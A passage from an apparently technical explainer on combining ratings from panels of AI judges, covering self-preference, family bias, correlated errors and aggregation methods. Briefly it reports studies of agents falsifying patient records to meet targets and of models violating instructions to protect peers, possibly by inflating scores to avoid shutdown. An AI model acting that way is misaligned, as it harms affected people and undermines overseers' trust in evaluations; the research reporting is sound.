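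Developers can avoid most of this effect by leaving out the labels, as the mutual-evaluation studies by Gao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues did. This is harder when a model revises its own draft, because the instructions usually make clear whose draft it is.

### Models from the same family

Hiding authorship and excluding self-ratings may not be enough if a judge also favours related models. Developers often build new models from the components, training data or outputs of older ones, so models with different names can have a lot in common. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) extended the study of self-preference to judges that mark answers against a rubric, but the clearest evidence here on whether judges favour related models comes from image captions.

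Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models that can process images write captions for 4,500 pictures. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions. The researchers adjusted the average scores for each judge's severity and for the quality of each model's captions. The remaining differences show whether a judge rates a particular model's captions more generously than the other judges do.

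All 12 models favoured their own captions by this measure. Judges also favoured some related models. Four of the models build on Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, and nine of the 12 ratings these four gave one another were more generous than average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, one of which reuses a component and training data from it.

These results are only suggestive. If the ratings were equally likely to fall on either side of the average, about six of the 12 would be generous by chance, so nine is not strong evidence. The measure also counts how far a rating lies from those of the other judges in standard deviations, so a small difference in points can produce a high value if the other judges agree closely. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other even though they come from different developers, so belonging to the same family can't explain every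 such preference.

Koyama and colleagues also combined the ratings of five of the judges, giving each judge a weight. InternVL2.5-8B had rated its own captions 3.03 standard deviations higher than the average judge did, but the combined judge rated them only 0.34 higher. The combination agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o alone on one benchmark and slightly worse on another. Combining the judges therefore weakened their individual preferences, but the researchers needed human ratings to set the weights.

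### Models that make the same mistakes

Model family is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity directly from the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA).

CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), but calculates both kinds of agreement differently. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. If the models report how likely they are to choose each option, CAPA uses those probabilities and not only their top choices. For questions with n options, the chance agreement is

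p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (n − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first part is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 five-option questions correctly and always commit to a single option. Their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.65. If both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12, and they pick the same wrong option on 9 of those 12, they agree on 81 questions, so CAPA is (0.81 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.46. If they had picked different wrong options on all 12, CAPA would be 0.20. Error consistency, an older measure, records only whether each model is right or wrong, so it would be 0.5 in both cases.

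Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge the written answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges had to mark each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

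The share of a model's answers that a judge accepted correlated with the model's similarity to that judge, with an average correlation of 0.84 across all the judges. Much of this could reflect quality, since an accurate model tends both to resemble an accurate judge and to deserve a high score. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for all nine judges, though it was generally weaker for larger judges.

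This kind of favouritism can occur without the judge recognising which model wrote an answer. If a judge without an answer key shares another model's misconception, it will probably accept the resulting mistake. The same mechanism may explain part of ordinary self-preference, since a judge shares all its own misconceptions. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the excess that Roytburg and colleagues found remained when they compared the judge's wrong answer with the same wrong answer from another model.

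Choosing a judge from a different developer may also become less helpful as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own group. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, so their mistakes were more alike even after the adjustment for chance. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

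The study can't show that similarity causes the generous ratings, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. It dates from February 2025 and uses multiple-choice questions, so the trend may differ among current models or in open-ended work. If the trend continues, it will be harder to assemble panels of judges whose errors are independent.

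### How much does it matter in practice?

The effect of self-preference on a panel depends on how much weight the biased judge has. Suppose A, B and C each add one point to their own answers. In a plain mean, each model's answer gains a third of a point, so the ranking of the three models stays the same. With the inverse-variance weights calculated earlier, A's answer gains 0.73 points and C's gains 0.08. Giving more weight to the most reliable judge therefore also gives more weight to its self-preference. Equal weights don't solve the problem if some judges favour themselves and others do the opposite, as in the April study. Excluding self-ratings does solve it, and they can be excluded from a trust matrix too.

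The effect was small in Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Its revised version tests 12 models on tasks where they can reach a performance target by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules. In one task, an agent has to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but finds only 30 who qualify, and it can alter the other patients' records. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as misconduct. The four judges are also among the 12 models tested, so the benchmark leaves out each judge's scores for its own runs.

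Including those scores would have changed the classification of only 6 of the 318 runs that the judges produced (1.9%) and would not have changed the ranking of the models. But three of the six runs were by GPT-5.5, whose misconduct rate would have fallen from 21.2% to 17.5%, just above the 16.2% of the next model, Llama 4 Maverick.

All six changes would have favoured the judge. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation of self-preference, but the scoring rule makes that outcome almost inevitable. For example, GPT-5.5 and Grok scored one of GPT-5.5's runs 0, while Claude and Gemini scored it 3. The median of all four scores is 1.5, which counts as safe, but without GPT-5.5's own score it is 3, which counts as misconduct. When the judges split evenly, the median is usually below 3, so removing a lenient self-score can turn a safe run into misconduct, but removing a harsh one normally changes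 nothing.

Comparing the scores directly gives better evidence. Gemini found misconduct in 38.8% of its own runs, while the median for the other three judges was 43.8%. The equivalent gap was 3.8 points for Grok, 2.5 for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude. Grok and GPT-5.5 were stricter than the other judges when they scored other models, so relative to their usual standards they were about 7 points more lenient towards themselves. Li and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

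Few verdicts changed partly because the panel takes the median of four judges' ratings, which limits the influence of any one judge. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges also agreed on whether misconduct had occurred. If a single judge scored its own work, there would be no other ratings to offset any bias. Excluding self-ratings doesn't rule out favouritism towards related models, since GPT-5.5 still judges two other OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

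*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes violate their instructions in order to protect another model. This suggests that a judge might inflate a peer's score if a low one would lead to the peer's shutdown.

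## How can ratings be combined when nobody knows which judge is reliable?

Developers often have only the panel's own ratings, so they cannot calculate inverse-variance weights like those for A, B and C. They can give every judge the same weight, or use the pattern of agreement among the judges to estimate which ones should get more. In all the methods below, the judges never see one another's ratings.

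### Giving every judge the same weight

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL), which later work often uses as a baseline. Three small models from different developers, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, score each output. If they mark outputs as right or wrong, the panel takes the majority verdict. If they score from 1 to 5, it takes the mean, because three judges often give three different scores.

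The panel's verdicts agreed with those of human annotators with a kappa of 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 on three sets of factual questions, where the prompt included the correct answer. GPT-4, then the usual choice for a single judge, had 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 and cost at least seven times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because its kappa on the first set rose to 0.725 when the prompt told it not to overthink. The panel beat its own best member by only 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second, and on the third one member, Haiku, did better alone, with 0.873. But the best member differed between sets, and a developer without human labels would not have known which one to pick.

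The mean is known to be sensitive to a single extreme rating. Suppose judge C gives a 9 and the other two judges give a 6 and a 7. If the program reading C's output fails to find the score and records 0, the mean drops from 7.33 to 4.33, while the median drops only from 7 to 6. If the program records 90, the mean rises to 34.3 and the median stays at 7.

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that judges' outputs were unreadable 0.6% of the time on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed on 33% of the items. They prove that if even one judge sometimes returns arbitrary numbers, the error of the mean has no upper limit, however large the panel. The error of the median stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the judges fail, which is at most one in a panel of three.

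Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' score vectors. It is the same as the ordinary median when judges score one quality, but it also works when they score several at once. If the truth is 2.5 for both accuracy and clarity on a scale of 0 to 5, a failed judge might return 0 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. Each score is possible on its own, but the pair is far from the other judges' pairs, so the geometric median gives it little weight.

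The researchers tested this by corrupting real judges' scores. In their most dramatic result, on a scale from 0 to 4, the mean had a typical error of about 4,951 points and the geometric median 9.2. A simple check for impossible scores would have prevented most of this error. Another test was more realistic because the corrupted scores stayed on the scale, at either 0 or 4. With 30% of the scores corrupted, the geometric median reduced one panel's typical error from about 1.45 to 1.18. On uncorrupted scores, it increased the error by at most 6.4%.

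A median protects a panel from a broken judge, but it does not identify the best one. On the example item, A's rating of 6 is exactly right, but it is the lowest of the three, so the median is B's 7. If the judges' errors follow a bell curve, this panel's median has an error variance of 1.46 over many items, which is slightly lower than the mean's 1.56 but much higher than A's own 1.00.

### When a majority does worse than its best member

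The case for majority voting goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of judges choose between two verdicts, and that each is independently right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority verdict of a panel of three or more is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If p is below one half, its accuracy approaches zero. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three judges, 83.7% with five and 92.2% with eleven.

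The theorem requires equally accurate judges, and real panels rarely have them. Suppose that A is right on 90% of pass-or-fail verdicts, and B and C on 60% each. The majority is right in three situations:

| Who is right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.324 |
| A and one of the others | 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.432 |
| B and C, but not A | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.036 |

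The total is 79.2%, so the vote is almost 11 points less accurate than A alone. B and C outvote A on 18% of the items, and A is right on most of those.

The best weights follow from Bayes' rule. If a pass and a fail are equally likely beforehand, a vote from a judge of accuracy p multiplies the odds of its verdict by p/(1 − p). Votes from independent judges multiply together, so their logarithms add up, and each judge's vote should have the weight

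w = log(p / (1 − p)).

With natural logarithms, A's weight is log 9 = 2.20, and B and C each have a weight of log 1.5 = 0.41. B and C together have 0.81, so A's verdict always wins and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. A judge that is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero. A judge that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote counts toward the opposite verdict.

B and C therefore never change the verdict, whereas in the weighted average of the first example every judge moved the result a little. Their votes still affect how likely the verdict is to be right. When both agree with A, the odds are 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 20.25 to 1, and A is right 95% of the time. When both disagree, the odds drop to 9 / 2.25 = 4 to 1, and A is right 80% of the time, which might be a good reason to ask a person. If B and C were each right more than 75% of the time, they could overrule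 A together.

A lenient judge needs separate weights for its passes and its fails, because its fails carry more information. If a judge passes 96% of good items and 75% of bad ones, roughly like the judges in the Singapore study, a pass adds only log(0.96/0.75) = 0.25 to the case for an item, while a fail adds log(0.25/0.04) = 1.83 to the case against it. A majority vote gives passes and fails equal weight.

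### Estimating accuracy from agreement

These weights seem to require the answers that nobody has. But if the judges err independently, how often they agree with one another depends on how accurate they are. Two judges with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This can be rearranged as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

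Over 100 items, judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would on average produce these votes:

| Votes | Items |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 |
| A alone against B and C | 18 |
| B alone against A and C | 24 |
| C alone against A and B | 24 |

A agrees with B on 34 + 24 = 58 items and with C on 58, but B and C agree on only 52. The left side of the formula is therefore 0.16 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64 for A, so A's accuracy is 0.9. The same method gives 0.6 for B and C, so all three accuracies can be calculated without any correct labels.

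Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same votes, because reversing every verdict does not change who agrees with whom. The method must therefore assume that the judges are, on the whole, better than chance.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general procedure in 1979. It handles any number of judges and more than two possible ratings, and it works by repeated guessing:

1. Guess the correct label of every item, usually by majority vote.
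2. Score each judge against the guessed labels.
3. Use those scores to weight the judges' votes, and calculate how likely each label is to be correct.
4. Return to step 2 with the new labels, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

From the second round on, the labels are probabilities. If an item has a 70% chance of being good, passing it counts as 0.7 of a correct verdict. The next table shows the results of a simplified version on the votes above. This version gives each judge a single accuracy and assumes that both verdicts are equally likely before the votes are counted.

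| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| 2 | 78.3% | 69.6% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 77.2% | 67.0% | 45.1% |
| 6 | 77.1% | 64.3% | 50.8% |
| Final | 90.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

In the first round, the labels follow the majority, so all 18 items on which A disagrees with both B and C count as A's mistakes. A still comes out slightly ahead, because B and C are each outvoted more often, but its lead is too small to outweigh the two of them together. As the labels become less certain, the estimates for B and C fall faster than the estimate for A. In the sixth round, the procedure begins to favor A's ratings on those 18 items. The estimates then take several hundred more rounds to settle at the true values, because judges as weak as B and C provide little information about A.

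The full Dawid–Skene method estimates how often each judge gives each possible rating to items of each true rating, so it can reveal a judge's leniency as well as its overall accuracy. It assumes that the judges err independently once an item's true rating is fixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) considers this unrealistic for models with overlapping training data and shared prompts.

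### Too few items

The calculation worked because the example used exact averages. With 100 real items, B and C might easily agree on 54 instead of 52. If A still agreed with each of them on 58, its estimated accuracy would be 0.78 instead of 0.90. If B and C agreed on exactly 50, the formula would divide by zero.

The full tables need even more data, because on a five-point scale each judge's table has 25 entries, and a few hundred items leave many of them almost empty. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared several ways of combining ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models. The figures below are rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the panel ranked the items in the same order as people did. SummEval contains news summaries, and Topical-Chat contains replies in conversations.

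| Method | SummEval, 1,600 items | SummEval, 50 items | Topical-Chat, 360 items | Topical-Chat, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| Median | 0.523 | 0.529 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 |

Dawid–Skene was clearly better than the mean on all 1,600 summaries. With only 50, it lost nearly all of that advantage, and the trimmed mean, which discards each item's highest and lowest ratings, did better. The median did worst on Topical-Chat, perhaps because some of its scales have only two or three points, so taking the median removes most of the difference between a close decision and a unanimous one.

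AGORA, Ahn's own method, needs only five numbers per judge on a five-point scale. It assumes that each item has a hidden quality θ, and that a judge gives it a rating of at least k with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β_k))).

The sensitivity α describes how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the thresholds β_k describe its severity. A judge that gives good and bad items similar ratings has an α near zero and hardly affects the result. A judge's weight grows roughly with the square of α.

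The five judges in the table were deliberately unequal, which favours this kind of method. Ahn also drew 30 panels at random from 14 models and gave them 50 items at a time. With these panels, AGORA's average correlation on SummEval was 0.518, compared with 0.510 for the mean. On a third benchmark, of translations, both scored 0.442. Dawid–Skene scored below the mean on all three benchmarks. The plain mean is therefore hard to improve on when there are few items and no obvious outliers among the judges.

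A developer can estimate in advance, without human labels, whether weighting will help. Ahn calculates how well each judge's ratings correlate with those of the others, and how much this figure varies from judge to judge. AGORA tended to gain more over the mean when the variation was larger, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.61 on the two benchmarks tested.

### Weights that depend on the question

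Dawid–Skene ignores what the items are about. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha et al., 2025) adds a small language model that reads each question and answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The method also learns how often each judge recognises a right answer and how often it recognises a wrong one. It trains on the judges' own votes, without the correct labels, and a penalty keeps very confident judges from dominating. To reach a verdict, it combines the small model's estimate with the judges' votes, using pass-and-fail weights like those described above. In one version, the judges' recognition rates also change from question to question.

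Sun and colleagues tested panels of eight to ten judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The HaluEval task is to decide whether a reply in a dialogue contains invented facts, and the Chatbot Arena task is to identify which of two answers people preferred.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 76.8% | 67.8% | 64.7% |
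| SkillAggregation, skills vary by question | 81.1% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

The large gain on HaluEval comes partly from the small model's own ability to spot invented facts. When the researchers trained it to imitate the majority vote and then used it without the judges, it reached 78.8%, more than the vote itself. On the other two benchmarks the gains were about one point or less, and Dawid–Skene did better on Chatbot Arena.

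Correcting the judges' position bias helped more than any of these weights, and it doesn't require estimating any judge's reliability. When Sun and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results, the majority vote's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 63.9% to 66.3%, and SkillAggregation's lead over a plain average shrank to less than 0.1 points.

The method also uses some labels. The researchers used 250 labelled examples to choose its settings, and a few labelled examples to remove judges that performed near chance from two of the three panels. With only 1,000 items to learn from, the method did not always beat the majority vote.

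### Comparing pairs with judges of unequal reliability

For judges that compare answers in pairs, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Each answer i has a score s_i, and the model assumes that a judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best match all the comparisons, so the other evidence about the same answers limits the effect of one odd verdict. But the model treats every judge as equally reliable. Fitting it to a panel's pooled verdicts gives the same scores as averaging the judges' probabilities first and then fitting it to the averages.

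Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, give each judge k its own number, σ_k, which divides the difference between the scores:

P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k)).

For a lead of one point, a judge with σ_k = 0.5 prefers the better answer 88% of the time, while a judge with σ_k = 4 does so only 56% of the time. The method, BT-σ, finds the scores and the σ values together by maximising

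Σ [p log P_k + (1 − p) log(1 − P_k)],

where p is the probability that judge k actually gave to i over j, and the sum covers all judges and pairs. A judge whose preferences don't fit any common ranking ends up with a large σ_k, and its verdicts then have little effect on the scores. Only the ratios between the σ values have meaning, since doubling every score and every σ changes nothing.

The judges were eight open models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. They compared all 16 summaries of each of 100 articles on SummEval, and six replies in each of 60 conversations on Topical-Chat. The table shows rank correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four qualities such as coherence and fluency.

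| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, all judges equal | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| BT-σ | 50.5 | 59.8 |

BT-σ also did better than the other methods on NovelEval, a set of 21 questions about recent events. Most of the improvement over simple averaging comes from the Bradley–Terry model itself, and the reliability parameter adds only just over one point on each benchmark. On SummEval, the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, scored 50.4 with ordinary Bradley–Terry. The panel of eight therefore did no better than its best member, although BT-σ reached that level without anyone having to identify the best judge.

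Qian and colleagues checked whether the σ values reflect real reliability. The correlation between 1/σ_k and a judge's agreement with human scores was 72.2% on SummEval and 67.4% on Topical-Chat. These correlations are encouraging, but with only eight judges, a correlation of 72.2% is compatible with true values from about 4% to 95%.

The correlation with a judge's internal consistency was higher, at 90.3% on SummEval. A consistent judge avoids cycles, in which it prefers one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. BT-σ therefore seems to measure consistency more closely than accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, however bad its judgement is. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect such a preference if most judges share it.

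BT-σ also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which many commercial models don't provide. A variant that uses only the verdicts did worse than BT-σ on SummEval (48.3) but slightly better on Topical-Chat (60.2), where the judges contradicted themselves more often.

### When judges' scores are enough to rank models

Developers often care less about rating individual items than about finding the best of several models. This is easier, and sometimes possible without knowing how accurate the judge is. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is possible.

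When there are only two possible scores, such as right and wrong, a single imperfect judge can be enough to rank models correctly. If a share π of a model's answers is right, and the judge passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, it passes f + (t − f)π of that model's answers. As long as t is larger than f, this rises with π, so better models get higher pass rates. The lenient judge in the earlier example shrank the gap between two models but kept them in the right order.

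This result requires t and f to be the same for every model under evaluation, which fails if the judge favours its own answers or those of related models. Vossler and colleagues prove that the ranking can still be recovered when judges favour themselves, provided there are at least two judges and four models and each judge treats all models except itself alike. Their proof assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how many questions a real test needs.

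With three or more possible scores, the guarantee disappears. Suppose that a judge marks the answers of models X and Y as wrong (1 point), partly right (2) or right (3):

| | Wrong | Partly right | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, according to the judge | 50% | 5% | 45% | 1.95 |
| Y, according to the judge | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.90 |
| X, if the judge is harsh | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2.00 |
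| Y, if the judge is harsh | 10% | 60% | 30% | 2.20 |

If the judge is always right, X is better. If it instead marks half of all partly right answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes, the last two rows give the true figures, and Y is better. Both explanations fit the judge's scores perfectly, and more answers from the same models would not show which is correct. Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges does not remove the problem either.

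The theorem is consistent with Dawid–Skene, which estimates entire tables of errors without labels. The theorem uses only how often each judge gives each score to each model, while Dawid–Skene also uses which judges agree on the same item. This agreement can reveal that a judge is harsh, but only if the judges' errors are independent.

Vossler and colleagues instead assign probabilities to the possible error rates and calculate the resulting uncertainty in the ranking. On GPQA, two small judges rated answers from 19 models. A standard method that accounts only for the limited number of questions produced 95% intervals for each model's rank, but these contained the true rank just 72% of the time. Including uncertainty about the judges and leaving out self-ratings raised this to 85%. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems with three possible scores, the standard intervals contained the true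 rank 54% of the time. The new method raised this only to 56% when it assumed that each judge treated all models alike, but to 72% when it allowed for some variation between models and 90% when it allowed for much more.

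## Can shared errors make the wrong judge look most reliable?

Dawid–Skene and similar methods estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, assuming that they err independently. But judges that make the same mistake also agree, and these methods then overestimate their accuracy. The damage depends on how closely the judges' errors are related and whether the judges that share a mistake outnumber the rest.

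### The effective number of judges

Suppose that n judges have no bias and the same error variance v, and that the errors of every two judges have a correlation of ρ. The mean of their ratings then has an error variance of

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent judges it would be v / n. The panel is therefore worth as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, a formula that comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For three judges with an error variance of 3, a correlation of 0.5 raises the variance of the mean from 1 to 2, so the panel is worth 1.5 judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 9 / 4.52, or about two. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.3 in this case.

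*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations in nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. On MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. For these three datasets, the ground truth is the most common answer among 100 people. On RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the correct choice is fixed. Each test used 1,000 items.

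| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others. Some items are harder for everyone, which makes errors coincide even among unrelated judges. To account for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them, but the grouping explained only a small part of the gap on MNLI.

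Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. But the correlation was highest on RewardBench, where the answers don't depend on a vote, so ambiguity is probably not the main cause.

Mixing model families did not help much. On average, the correlation between two judges was only 0.047 higher when they came from the same family. The three most closely correlated pairs all combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven amounted to 1.93 effective judges, fewer than the 2.09 for an average group of seven. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items, which fits the finding by Goel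 and colleagues that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective judges.

Some pairs were much less alike, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, whose correlation was 0.16. Measuring the correlations is therefore better than relying on developers' names, although it requires labels for a sample of items. Kohli found that the estimate settled after about 200 to 300 labeled items.

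### How a majority can reverse the ranking

Correlated errors do more than waste judges. They can also make the least accurate judges look the most accurate. Consider an idealised panel of five judges, three of them closely related, that pass or fail 100 items:

| Items | Correct verdict | Three related judges | Two other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 good items | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 35 items with an obvious fault | Fail | Fail | Fail |
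| 30 items with a subtle flaw | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The related judges miss every subtle flaw, so they are right on only 70 of the 100 items, while the other two judges are right on all of them. But the related judges are the majority, so scoring each judge against the majority verdict ranks the less accurate judges higher, giving them an accuracy of 100% and the other two 70%.

Weighting the votes makes this worse. Dawid–Skene usually starts by using the majority verdicts as its guessed labels. Here the related judges match all of those labels, so they receive too much weight for any later round to change a verdict.

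A better starting point would not solve the problem, because the wrong explanation fits the assumption of independence better than the truth does. The wrong explanation, that the majority is right, requires two judges to have independently erred on the same 30 items, while the true one requires three. The chance that a judge with an error rate of 30% errs on exactly those 30 items is 0.3³⁰ × 0.7⁷⁰, or about 3 in 10²⁷. Because the true explanation requires one more such coincidence, a method that gives each judge a single accuracy and assumes independence will assign it a far lower likelihood.

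The votes do show that some errors are shared, but not which judges share them. If the judges were independent, the earlier formula for working out three judges' accuracies from their agreement would give each judge roughly the same accuracy in every trio. Instead, with two related judges and one other, it gives the related judges 100% and the other judge 70%. With one related judge and both others, it gives the related judge 70% and the others 100%.

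A developer who knew that the three judges were near-copies could count them as one, and the other two would win by two votes to one. But those two also agree on every item, so treating them as copies too would leave one vote on each side.

Real panels are less extreme. On Kohli's MNLI items, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. On AlphaNLI, it did slightly better than the majority vote, 89.5% to 88.7%. Weighting the judges by their true accuracies, which requires labels, gained at most 0.2 points on any dataset.

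### Modelling the links between judges

The Ising model was developed to describe magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* uses it for judges that tend to vote the same way. If J_j is 1 when judge j passes an item and 0 when it fails it, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label y, is proportional to

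exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k),

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. The number h_j describes how readily judge j passes items with label y. The coupling W_jk describes how two judges' votes are linked once the label is fixed. If judge k passes an item, the odds that judge j also passes it are multiplied by exp(W_jk), with the other votes held constant. A coupling of zero means no direct link, and a negative coupling means that the two judges tend to differ. If all the couplings are zero, the judges are independent.

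The researchers fitted the model to ten judges on three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most strongly coupled pair on each task. Their coupling reached 0.69 for toxic comments, so a pass from one doubled the odds of a pass from the other. Judges from different families had an average coupling of 0.30 on that task, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Family mattered more here than in Kohli's study, but judges from different families were still linked.

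In the simpler version of the model, the couplings are the same for good and bad items, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the couplings. In the fuller version, the couplings depend on the label, so agreement between two judges can itself be evidence. Suppose every judge passes half of the good items and half of the bad ones, but nearly all the judges vote alike on each good item and split evenly on each bad one. Each judge alone is then useless, and a method that assumes independence can do no better than guess, but a rule that checks only whether the judges agree becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

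The paper also constructs a panel of three judges in which ignoring the links can reverse a confident verdict. For one pattern of votes, the item has a 3.8% chance of being good, but a method that assumes independence puts the chance at 96.8%, even when it uses the correct pass rates for every judge. This pattern is rare. Over all eight possible patterns, ignoring the links lowers accuracy from 86.2% to 83.8%.

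The gains on real data were larger. The tasks were to decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a news summary is correct.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
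| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The fuller version has 90 couplings for ten judges, so it needs many items. The first two tasks had 2,500 or more items, but the summary task had only 1,000, and there the fuller version was no better than the simpler one.

These results are more encouraging than Kohli's. Kohli tested a method that uses labels to choose weights that allow for correlated errors. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. The two studies used different panels and tasks, and Kohli did not test the Ising model. The Ising paper's main comparison leaves out the best single judge, and on three of Kohli's four datasets the best single judge beat every way of combining the votes.

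Fitting the Ising model doesn't require labels, because it uses the same kind of repeated guessing as Dawid–Skene. But the researchers tuned some settings by hand for the best performance, and a developer without labels couldn't tell which settings perform best.

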